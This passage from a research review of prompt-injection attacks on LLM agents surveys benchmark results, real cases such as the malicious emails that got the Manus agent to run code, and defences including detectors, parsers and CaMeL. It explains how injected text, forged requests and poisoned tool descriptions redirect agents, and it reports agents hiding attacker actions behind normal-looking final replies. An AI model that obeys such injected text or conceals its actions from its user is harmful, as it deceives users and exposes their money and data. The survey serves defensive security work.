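GPT-5 also did poorly in a much larger test, but that test does not support the general rule. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models as agents in a command-line terminal, on 40 tasks such as debugging and setting up software. It planted instructions in places these agents normally read, including files, file names and terminal output. The 56 attack scenarios range from stealing credentials to inserting backdoors.

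In 26,220 runs without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, as scored by a judge model. Fixed checks for concrete damage, such as a modified credential, gave a rate of 15.4%. By the judge's scoring, the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, the opposite of what *PlanFlip* claims, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). Newer models were not reliably safer, since a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, 41.9%.

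Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers and found that it tended to miss successful attacks. For GPT-5.4, the attack success rate was 19.6% by the fixed checks and 12.6% by the judge. The lowest rate in the study, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit stopped many of its runs early.

GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a prerequisite for the user's task, carried them out, and then did the requested work. In these cases, the attacker had added a step to the plan and left the rest intact. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. No model openly refused in more than 1.0% of runs.

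Attack success rates also varied greatly with the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues reran 456 successful combinations of task and attack in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% succeeded again.

### Rates for current models

The lowest published rates come from developers' own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attack success fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The 3.77% rate is for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Direct attacks, where the malicious text arrives in the chat itself, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

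These are averages per query, so they do not show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. OpenAI also tests Astra with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, but it uses the same approach to train the model to resist, so the test may make the model look more resistant than it is. Even a 0.21% success rate would matter to an attacker who can send one email to many people. If that rate held for 10,000 agents that each read the email once, about 21 would follow the attacker's instructions.

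Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success rates by number of attempts, and Schneier (2026) quotes the main figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. On an indirect injection benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Among other developers' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 20.0%. Anthropic published this comparison and its own models did best in it, so an independent replication would be useful.

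Attack success rates also depend heavily on where the agent works. The rates below are for three Claude models released in 2026 and come from VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.6, its later article on Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | – |
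| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, 1 attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | Web browser | 3.7% | 0% |

The safeguards are added around the model, so the figures in the last column may not hold for a company that builds its own agent on the bare model. The 0% for Opus 5 comes from 129 test scenarios, too few to rule out a low rate of successful attacks.

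Extra attempts help the attacker less than they would if attempts were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once within 24 attempts. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks seem to succeed quickly on some test cases and almost never on others.

These results don't directly contradict *PlanFlip*, because the tests count whether the attacker reached a goal rather than how far the plan moved. But they are a better guide to current risk. A single injection now nearly always fails against the most resistant models. That is much less reassuring if the attacker has many attempts or many victims, or if the agent runs on a cheaper model. It also doesn't show how well a defended agent resists an attacker who has studied its defences.

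### Cases in real products

Researchers have also found working attacks on products that people use, such as the 2025 email to ChatGPT about staff restructuring. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a more serious case, in which the security firm Salt Labs tested Manus, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail account. Manus flagged the first malicious email to its owner, but Salt Labs noticed that the agent had started to follow the email's instructions and stopped only because a security mechanism intervened.

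Another email got past that mechanism and led Manus to run the researchers' harmless code on a server. This added a step that ran code to what had been a request to read email. Manus warned its owner only after the code had run, too late for the check to stop it. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and has since said it is fixed.

VentureBeat also covers a case of file theft through Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, which the security firm PromptArmor discovered.

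A July 2026 case shows a limit of checking the plan against the request. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks as though the user had asked for it, and get the assistant to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because it would then read the data silently.

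The attacker forged the request instead of planting text for the agent to read, so this was not prompt injection. A reference plan would not have helped, because it would have come from the forged request and every step would have matched it. All of these cases come from security researchers, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence of how often criminals carry out such attacks.

### Attacks the user never sees

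In the Manus case the owner at least got a warning. Often there is no sign at all. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, a study from August, divided successful attacks by what the agent's final reply reveals. A success is *overt* if the reply discloses the attacker's action and *covert* if it does not. The overall attack success rate is the sum of the two:

ASR = CSR + OSR

where CSR is the covert success rate and OSR the overt one. GPT-4o decided which label applied. It chose overt if, for example, the reply mentioned an account number that only the attacker had supplied.

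Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks to see what separated overt cases from covert ones. The agent's reply tends to describe whatever it did last. In 70.92% of overt cases, the agent stopped right after the attacker's action and reported it. In 67.70% of covert cases, it returned to the user's task before replying, and the reply covered only that task. This pattern does not explain about 30% of the cases in each group.

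They then designed an attack that aims for a covert result and ran it on AgentDojo, with 949 combinations of user task and attacker goal. All four target models are older ones. Without defences, the results were:

| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded with no sign in the reply | Share of successes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
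| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

This raised the covert rate by 3.8 to 12.0 percentage points compared with the strongest existing attack. An attack can succeed without staying hidden. Another attack succeeded almost as often against Llama-3.3-70B, at 32.1%, but stayed hidden only 2.6% of the time.

Defences reduced the number of successful attacks without making the remaining ones easier to see. One defence, which checked whether each proposed tool call served the user's task, cut the success rate against Qwen3-235B from 55.4% to 11.2%. Covert attacks accounted for 10.8 of the remaining 11.2 percentage points, so someone judging the defence by the agent's replies would have seen almost nothing wrong.

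The study covers single requests, so it cannot show whether a user would find out later, for instance when a supplier complains. It also assumes that the user sees only the final reply, but some products display each step. An overt attack can still do harm, because by the time the reply mentions a transfer to an unknown account, the money has already gone.

In the invoice task, an agent could email private files halfway through and still pay the supplier, add the calendar entry and truthfully report both. A changed account number would be even harder to spot, because the agent would give the reply the user expected, that it had paid the invoice.

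## Can injected text be removed before the agent plans?

Users often cannot tell from the agent's reply that an attack has succeeded, so a defence has to work before the agent does any harm. The earliest point to intervene is before the attacker's text reaches the planner. If the agent chooses one step at a time, the developer has to process every tool result before it joins the context. The developer can screen the text, mark it as data, cut it down to the fields the task needs, or train the model to disregard instructions in it. The developer can also leave the text unchanged and give the agent fewer tools that an attacker could misuse.

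### Detectors

A detector is usually a small classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. If the score for a tool result exceeds a threshold, the system drops the result, or stops the task and asks a person. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy on collections of prompts, which don't look much like the records and confirmations that tools return. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on tool results. To guarantee clean results, Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with no model and no injections. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls, and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. The tests also covered τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and BIPIA, a benchmark of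 emails, tables and code.

In the table below, the two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold on AgentDojo. The last three columns show the share of injections caught when the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of clean text.

| Detector | Clean results flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
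| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard looks excellent on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. One of its false alarms was a message confirming a password change, which it gave the maximum score of 1.00. The user had asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill, so the detector would have blocked a legitimate payment.

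PIGuard's training data seems to explain this. It included 1,116 examples in BIPIA's format and 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacker instructions, but the instructions appeared only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those with new ones. Training on the instructions did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs had trained on injections inside documents and tool results. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that contained agent or tool-output injections.

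When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tool results contain an injection. At the rates measured on AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 2 would catch about seven of them and flag about 100 clean results, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

Larger models did not do better. When Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections at the same false-positive rate. Liu did not test DataSentinel, a 2025 detector that uses a language model fine-tuned against attacks that adapt to it. All the attacks in Liu's study are static, so the detection rates are upper limits.

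Detectors have more trouble when outside text contains instructions that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page that requires the customer to log in first. Each of the 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes at least one such instruction. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks without a defence or an attack, but only 10.0% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI's detector.

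Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce task completion when there was no attack. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 20.8% of the tasks with it and 55.5% without it, because the system discarded each flagged result, including the information the task needed. Attacks still succeeded 27.2% of the time, down from 37.8% without the defense.

A more precise method is to delete only the injected words. *CommandSans* (2025) does this with a small model that examines individual tokens, and it cut attack success from 3.5% to 1.1% in one setting. Deletion can also preserve much more of the user's task than detection does. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 68.0% of attacked AgentDojo tasks with a sanitizer that cleaned the tool data, compared with 32.0% with a detector. The paper also found a bill-paying task in which the injection had replaced the details of the bill, so even perfect cleaning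 would leave the agent without the information it needed to pay.

### Marking the text as data

Spotlighting, a method from 2024, puts delimiters around untrusted text or encodes it, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. A similar method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result. Neither requires another model, but the agent still reads the attacker's text.

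The delimiters help some models only a little. In Li and colleagues' tests, they reduced attack success from 37.8% to 27.6% for GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but attack success rose from 11.9% to 14.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that two newer models resisted a static attack on AgentDojo's banking tasks without any defence. With spotlighting, one made the attacker's payment in 2 of 20 cases. That sample is too small to show that marking makes attacks more likely to succeed, but the result gives little reason to rely on marking.

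### Keeping only the fields the task needs

A parser can remove an injection without detecting it, by extracting the data the agent needs and discarding everything else. Yu and colleagues built such a defence, called ParseData, on the observation that tools often return far more than the task requires. An agent that needs one email address may get a whole contact record, including a comments field that an attacker can write in.

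When the agent chooses a tool, ParseData prompts a language model to specify the expected data, its format, and its logical limits. For example, an age should be a number between 0 and 120. After the tool runs, the model uses these specifications to extract the minimum data needed for the next step. Only this extract enters the agent's context.

Parsing doesn't help much if the user wants a summary of an entire email, because the task needs the text that contains the injection. Yu and colleagues therefore added CheckTool, which gives the text to a model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the system either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the part that triggered the call. Otherwise, the text goes through.

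They tested both components on AgentDojo with three static attacks. These are the results for two of their three models, with attack success measured under the strongest attack:

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b: utility, no attack | gpt-oss-120b: attack success | Qwen3-32B: utility, no attack | Qwen3-32B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 26.45% | 83.51% | 29.82% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 39.18% | 4.11% | 37.11% | 6.32% |
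| Spotlighting | 70.10% | 23.29% | 80.41% | 25.08% |
| Tool filtering | 64.95% | 5.69% | 72.16% | 7.90% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.45% | 0.53% | 45.36% | 0.11% |
| CheckTool, then ParseData | 44.33% | 0.32% | 37.11% | 0.00% |

The combined defence stops almost all of these attacks, but it nearly halves the number of tasks that Qwen3-32B completes. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to CheckTool, which sometimes treats ordinary data as a trigger and removes information the agent needs.

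ParseData alone looks like a better compromise. When ParseData was also given the conversation so far, Qwen3-32B completed 72.16% of tasks with no attack present, and average attack success was 0.69%. That average covers four conditions, including one with no attack, so the average over the three attacks is about 0.9%. The same change made Llama 3.1 70B much less useful, apparently because the extra text confused it.

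The parser is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text. Yu and colleagues did not test attacks written to manipulate the parser, so their low rates don't show how well it would resist them.

### Training the model to disregard instructions in data

Developers can also train the agent's own model. *StruQ* splits the input into a request and data, then fine-tunes the model to answer only the request. SecAlign, a later method, uses preference optimisation to train the model to favour responses that follow the user over responses that follow instructions in the data. The instruction hierarchy extends this to several sources by giving the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over anything in third-party content.

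Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a 2025 version of Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues consider it one of the more practical defences because it completed 53.4% of AgentDyn's tasks under attack. Attacks on the ordinary Llama model succeeded only slightly more often, at 11.9%, but it completed just 6.2% of the tasks. It may also have been too weak to carry out many of the attacker's tasks, so the comparison probably understates what Meta SecAlign's training achieved.

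The model may learn to reject instructions that look out of place. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded within three attempts 3.2% of the time when they obviously abandoned the user's task, but 36.7% of the time when they sought a wrong answer that resembled the right one.

Newer methods also train against an attacker that changes its approach. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, starting from the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker could revise its next injection after seeing how the defender responded to the last one. The defender received a reward of 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely, and −1 if the attack succeeded, even if the defender finished the task. These rewards discourage the defender from avoiding attacks by doing nothing.

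Against an adapting attacker, attack success fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Training against fixed attacks alone reduced attack success only to 31.0%. Most of the improvement came in a final stage, when the defender learned from other models' successful runs under attack; before that stage, attack success was still 25.8%. The results are promising but come from one preprint and seven simulated domains, and an attacker developed separately might find weaknesses that the training missed.

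OpenAI similarly uses automated attackers to find new injections against its deployed browser agent, then trains updated models to resist them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse.

### Offering fewer tools

In tool filtering, a language model reads the user's request before the task starts and selects the tools the task seems to need. The agent cannot call any others. This step doesn't examine the untrusted text. For the invoice, the model might keep tools for searching the inbox, opening a message, transferring money and adding calendar entries. If the agent then reads an instruction to email private files to someone, it has no tool for sending email.

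In Yu and colleagues' tests, the filter reduced the attack success rate for gpt-oss-120b from 26.45% to 5.69% without reducing the number of tasks the model completed. The filter can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task already needs, such as one that only changes the payee.

Tool filtering also has to predict which tools the task will need before the agent has read anything. If the invoice turns out to be on a website, an agent with only email, banking and calendar tools can't retrieve it. On *AgentDyn*, where every task requires the agent to adapt its plan, tool filtering reduced GPT-4o's task completion rate from 53.3% to 8.3% when there was no attack.

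### Why honest and fraudulent invoices look alike

Before the agent plans, there is no proposed action to check, so a detector can only estimate from the text whether an instruction is hostile. An honest invoice can contain an outsider's instruction to transfer money, such as "pay by Friday to this account", and a fraudulent invoice can use the same sentence with a different account number.

Suppose the doctored invoice asks for private files, as in case (a). A good detector would probably flag a crude command to ignore the user. The system would then withhold the invoice, which protects the files but leaves the supplier unpaid. If the attacker instead presents the request as part of the supplier's routine compliance check, the text gives the detector much less evidence of an attack. OpenAI reports that systems that classify incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this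 kind, and keyword filters missed every attack in *PlanFlip*.

A parser would do better here because it doesn't have to classify the request for files. If its specification covers only the amount, the account number and the due date, the request fits none of those fields and never reaches the planner.

In case (b), a detector has no suspicious instruction to find, and flagging the request for payment would mean flagging every invoice. The parser extracts the account number, confirms that it has the right format and passes it on. Checking that the account exists wouldn't help, because the attacker would supply a real one to receive the money.

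Parsing could even make the fraud harder to notice. Suppose the invoice includes a sentence explaining that the supplier has changed banks. A person who read it might call the supplier to check, but a parser that keeps only the account number would remove that sentence.

CheckTool doesn't solve this either. An invoice could trigger a payment call whether it is genuine or fraudulent, and removing the text that triggered the call could also remove the payment details.

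Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence misses such attacks. For example, a user might want to pay a doctor, and injected text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's.

Tests on other defences found the same weakness. In the *Landscape* survey, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, including delimiters and tool filtering, on tasks where GPT-4o-mini had to copy a value from a tool result into its next call. Attacks that changed the value remained highly successful, even against the defences that best blocked unwanted tools.

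Training a model to ignore instructions in an invoice doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the model must still use the invoice's data, including the account number.

### What these checks are worth

Supporters of these checks consider them useful even if they miss some attacks. A small detector can run on every tool result without changes to the agent, and removing crude attacks leaves fewer for the later checks to handle. Liu recommends using a detector as a filter alongside defences that restrict what the agent can do.

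Wang and colleagues found that delimiters and tool filtering did not slow the agent down. It took about 94% of the undefended agent's running time with delimiters and 84% with tool filtering, compared with 311% when another model checked its actions. They caution that tool filtering saves some of this time by ending tasks early.

Even simple text filters can stop crude attacks, and they take little compute, but they can also keep the agent from finishing its tasks. In *CT0* (2026), a fixed set of text patterns blocked all 64 attempts using two known attacks, 16 of which had succeeded without the filter. But the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks with the filter, down from 42 without it.

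A detector is most useful when crude attacks still work on the agent's model and the detector rarely flags the agent's normal tool results. It is less useful when the model already resists those attacks. The attacks a detector misses are also likely to be more plausible, so later checks may have fewer but harder cases to handle.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI considers firm guarantees "challenging", but expects to reduce the risk over time by repeatedly finding and responding to attacks. That is plausible for attacks that resemble known ones, but less so for a false account number, which needn't look like an attack.

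If the system discards any result that looks injected, an attacker who can add text to a result can also use the detector to keep the agent from seeing it. For example, someone who wants the supplier to go unpaid could add an obvious injection to the invoice so that the detector blocks it. None of the 41 defences in the *Landscape* survey protects against attacks that only try to stop an agent from working.

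## What is gained by planning before reading anything untrusted?

In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to its tool calls before it opens an email, so an attacker's text in the email can't change the list of steps. That text still enters the system, but the defence doesn't depend on a detector recognising it or a parser stripping it out before the planner reads it.

In the doctored invoice example, planning first works very well against case (a), in which the agent emails private files to an outside address, but does little against case (b), the false account number. Much of the later work tries to address case (b), but the fixes so far have greatly reduced the agent's utility.

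### A model that plans and a model that reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison advises developers to assume it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, ordinary software with no model in it, passes work between them.

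Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores the text as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the real text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the user when the privileged model requests it. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary. Willison allows the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model only if it is a category from a fixed list, because the controller can check it against the list.

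In this version, the privileged model can still choose one step at a time. It is safe regardless of when it plans, because it never sees the untrusted content.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single carelessly built feature that passes quarantined text to the privileged model removes all the protection. An attacker can also use the summary on the screen to deceive the user, for instance by telling them to paste private data into a website.

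Beurer-Kellner and colleagues later placed the dual-model design among six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the strictest pattern, the agent picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. This makes it immune to text in those results, but limits it to little more than simple customer service. Plan-then-execute is more permissive because results can be used in later calls.

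Map-reduce, another of the six, sends each document to a separate model that has no tools and accepts only a restricted answer. If an agent has to gather the month's invoices for the accounting department, each model only classifies its file as an invoice or not. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by planting a real invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues matched plan-then-execute to only three of their ten example applications: an operating-system assistant, a database agent, and an email and calendar assistant. The three did not include a software-engineering agent, which is unsurprising because such an agent usually has to read the code before it can plan its changes.

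### What the guarantee covers

Suppose that a planner writes a plan using only the user's request and the definitions of the available tools, and that both are trustworthy. If ordinary software then runs the plan without letting a model change it, nothing a tool returns can cause a call that the plan does not contain or cause calls to run in an order that the plan does not allow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this control-flow integrity, a term from systems security for confining a program to the paths that a policy permits.

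A plan without branches fixes the tool names f₁, f₂, …, fₙ and their order. It can't fix all the arguments θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ, because some of them come from tool results that don't exist yet. An attacker who controls those results may control the arguments that come from them.

Planning first still gives a stronger guarantee than tool filtering, because a plan with one transfer rules out a second transfer to the attacker.

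Branch steering weakens the guarantee somewhat. Loops do too, because text the agent reads can change how many times a loop runs. If the user asks the agent to pay every unpaid invoice in the inbox, an attacker who sends an invoice makes the loop run once more and gets paid, even though the agent follows its plan exactly.

The conditions on q and D also exclude some real attacks. A poisoned tool description corrupts D, and the forged request in the Claude for Chrome case corrupted q. The plan would then be wrong from the start, and the software would enforce it.

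IPIGuard, a defence from 2025, represents the plan as a graph instead of a list. Each node is a tool call, and an edge shows that one call needs the result of another. In the invoice example, the transfer would depend on the call that opens the message. The agent works through the graph and fills in missing arguments as results arrive. The graph makes the dependencies explicit, but a false account number can still pass from one call to the next.

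### CaMeL: a program whose values carry labels

Google DeepMind researchers built CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to address a weakness in the dual-model design. In their example, a user wants to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so someone who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then sends the right document to the wrong person. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted this as a flaw in the original dual-model proposal.

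In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a program written in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, a simplified program could look like this:

```
1  message = search_inbox("invoice from the supplier, today")
2  invoice = open_message(message)
3  details = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", invoice)
4  transfer(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
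5  add_calendar_entry("Supplier invoice paid", details.amount)
```

An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program. On line 3 it calls the quarantined model, which must return its answer in a set format, here an amount and an account number. The privileged model receives neither value.

The interpreter also attaches a label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their labels. In the invoice program, the labels might be:

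| Value | Origin | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The words "Supplier invoice paid" | The user's request | Anyone |
| `invoice` | An outside sender, through the inbox | The user and the supplier |
| `details.account` | The invoice, through the quarantined model | The user and the supplier |
| `details.amount` | The invoice, through the quarantined model | The user and the supplier |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a policy for that tool. A policy for sending email might allow the call if the user trusts the recipient and otherwise require the user's approval. Another might forbid emailing private data to anyone not permitted to read it.

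The split has a privacy benefit too. Extracting an account number is easier than writing the program, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the privileged model would then see the request but not the user's email.

### Both attacks, line by line

In case (a), the doctored invoice contains a request for private files. The interpreter opens the invoice on line 2, and the quarantined model reads the attacker's text on line 3. The text may fool that model completely, but the model has no tools, and its answer must be an amount and an account number. No line of the program reads private files or sends email, so the attack fails whatever the invoice contains, and no component has to recognise it as an attack.

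In case (b), the invoice contains the attacker's account number. Line 3 extracts it correctly and line 4 uses it as the payee. Every call matches the plan, so without a policy on transfers, the money goes to the attacker.

A policy could require the payee to come from the user or from a list of saved payees. `details.account` is labeled as coming from an outside email, so the interpreter would stop the transfer or ask the user. It would do the same for a genuine invoice, because its account number would have the same label. If asked, the user may well approve a false account number, because they never knew the real one.

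A better program would take the account number from the bank's record of the last payment to the supplier. If outsiders can't alter that record, the payee is trustworthy and the invoice supplies only the amount. The attacker could still inflate the amount, and a new supplier has no earlier payment to look up. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the privileged model will write a program that uses safe sources, so a policy is still needed to catch programs that use unsafe ones.

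Writing those policies is a large part of the work. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain them, and that people who are asked for approval too often start to approve everything. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, was "deeply nervous" about any system that needs end users to think about policies.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Other researchers have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo and found the same security but much lower utility. *AgentSys* (2026) compared CaMeL with an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini, and *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of the released code on all 629 attack cases and 97 user tasks.

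| Measure | No defence, *AgentSys* | CaMeL, *AgentSys* | CaMeL, *SecureClaw* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 30.66% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 63.54% | 29.97% | 29.9% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 48.27% | 33.39% | 31.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but even without an attack it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Attacks hardly changed how many tasks it completed, as one would expect from a planner that never reads the attacker's text.

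These figures probably understate how well CaMeL can perform. Both papers promote competing defences, so there was little incentive to tune CaMeL. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak choice for a design in which one model has to write a correct program without seeing any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the utility loss in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest. In its own tests on multi-agent systems, a version of CaMeL reduced utility less when the models were more capable.

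In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved its utility. The policies matter most in banking because a false payee does the most damage there, but legitimate banking tasks are also the ones that most often need a value from a bill or a letter.

### Leaks in the labels

Labels only help if they follow the data everywhere, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL. Suppose a policy forbids revealing whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks an email sent inside a branch that depends on the balance, but the branch can instead change a variable that the program tests later. CaMeL marks that variable as secret only if the branch runs, although the fact that it did not run can reveal just as much. If the branch doesn't run, the variable still appears public, so CaMeL allows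 an email that depends on it, and anyone watching for the email learns something about the balance.

The other gap is in the software around the interpreter, which can rerun a program after a failure and keeps no labels of its own. Whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret. If it does, each attempt leaks one bit, and enough attempts could leak the whole secret.

Someone who can only send an email probably couldn't exploit either gap, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the email. Still, the gaps show that CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every flow. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with such a proof, checked by computer. With its checks always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

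### When one agent gives another its instructions

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested what happens when an orchestrator delegates work to other agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent queried the database, the orchestrator had the results summarised, and a third agent sent the message. None of the agents had security policies, so only the plans protected them.

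The database contained an attacker's instruction to also send the applicants' details to an outside address. This did not change the database agent's program or the orchestrator's. But the orchestrator included the summary in the task it gave the messaging agent, which treated the whole task as its user's request. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the attacker's text and added an email to its plan. The paper calls this boundary laundering.

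Each agent followed a plan made from input it took to be trusted. But the label marking data as untrusted was lost when one agent's data reached another agent as a request.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving planner sees only the instruction. On a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately was evidently enough against most of the benchmark's attacks, but the 0.2% rate is weaker evidence of how it would hold up against attackers who know how the agents pass instructions to one another.

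### ACE: planning without the tool descriptions

CaMeL's planner reads the tool catalogue, and an attacker may have written parts of it. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) keeps the catalogue out of planning too. The paper assumes that the user has installed a malicious app and that the attacker controls the app's name, description, code and output.

One demonstration attacked IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, using two apps that calculate fares. The malicious app's description included an instruction for the planner to leave out the competing app. The planner followed it, and the user saw only the malicious app's fare. Hiding tool results from the planner would not stop this kind of attack, because it happens before any tool runs.

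ACE handles a request in three phases, and the name stands for them: abstract, concrete, execute.

In the abstract phase, a model reads only the request and, optionally, a trusted note about the setting. It defines the hypothetical apps it would need, each with a name, a description, and an input and output format. For the invoice, these might be a message finder, an invoice reader, a payment sender and a calendar writer. It then uses a reduced form of Python, with limited branches and loops, to write a program that calls them.

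The concrete phase matches each invented app to an installed one. Software first shortlists the installed apps whose descriptions are similar enough to the invented app's, and a second model then judges separately whether each shortlisted app can do the job. A description that disparages a competing app therefore has no effect, because the model isn't choosing between the two.

Before anything runs, ACE checks the completed plan for forbidden data flows. The request and every app have a security class, and the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Data of class x may flow into y if x ⊑ y. A value made from data of classes x and y gets their least upper bound, x ⊔ y, so the restrictions on both apply to it. In one example, ACE rejects a plan that loads bank details, which are financial data, and passes them to an email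 app cleared only for personal data. If every possible matching has a forbidden flow, ACE stops with an error.

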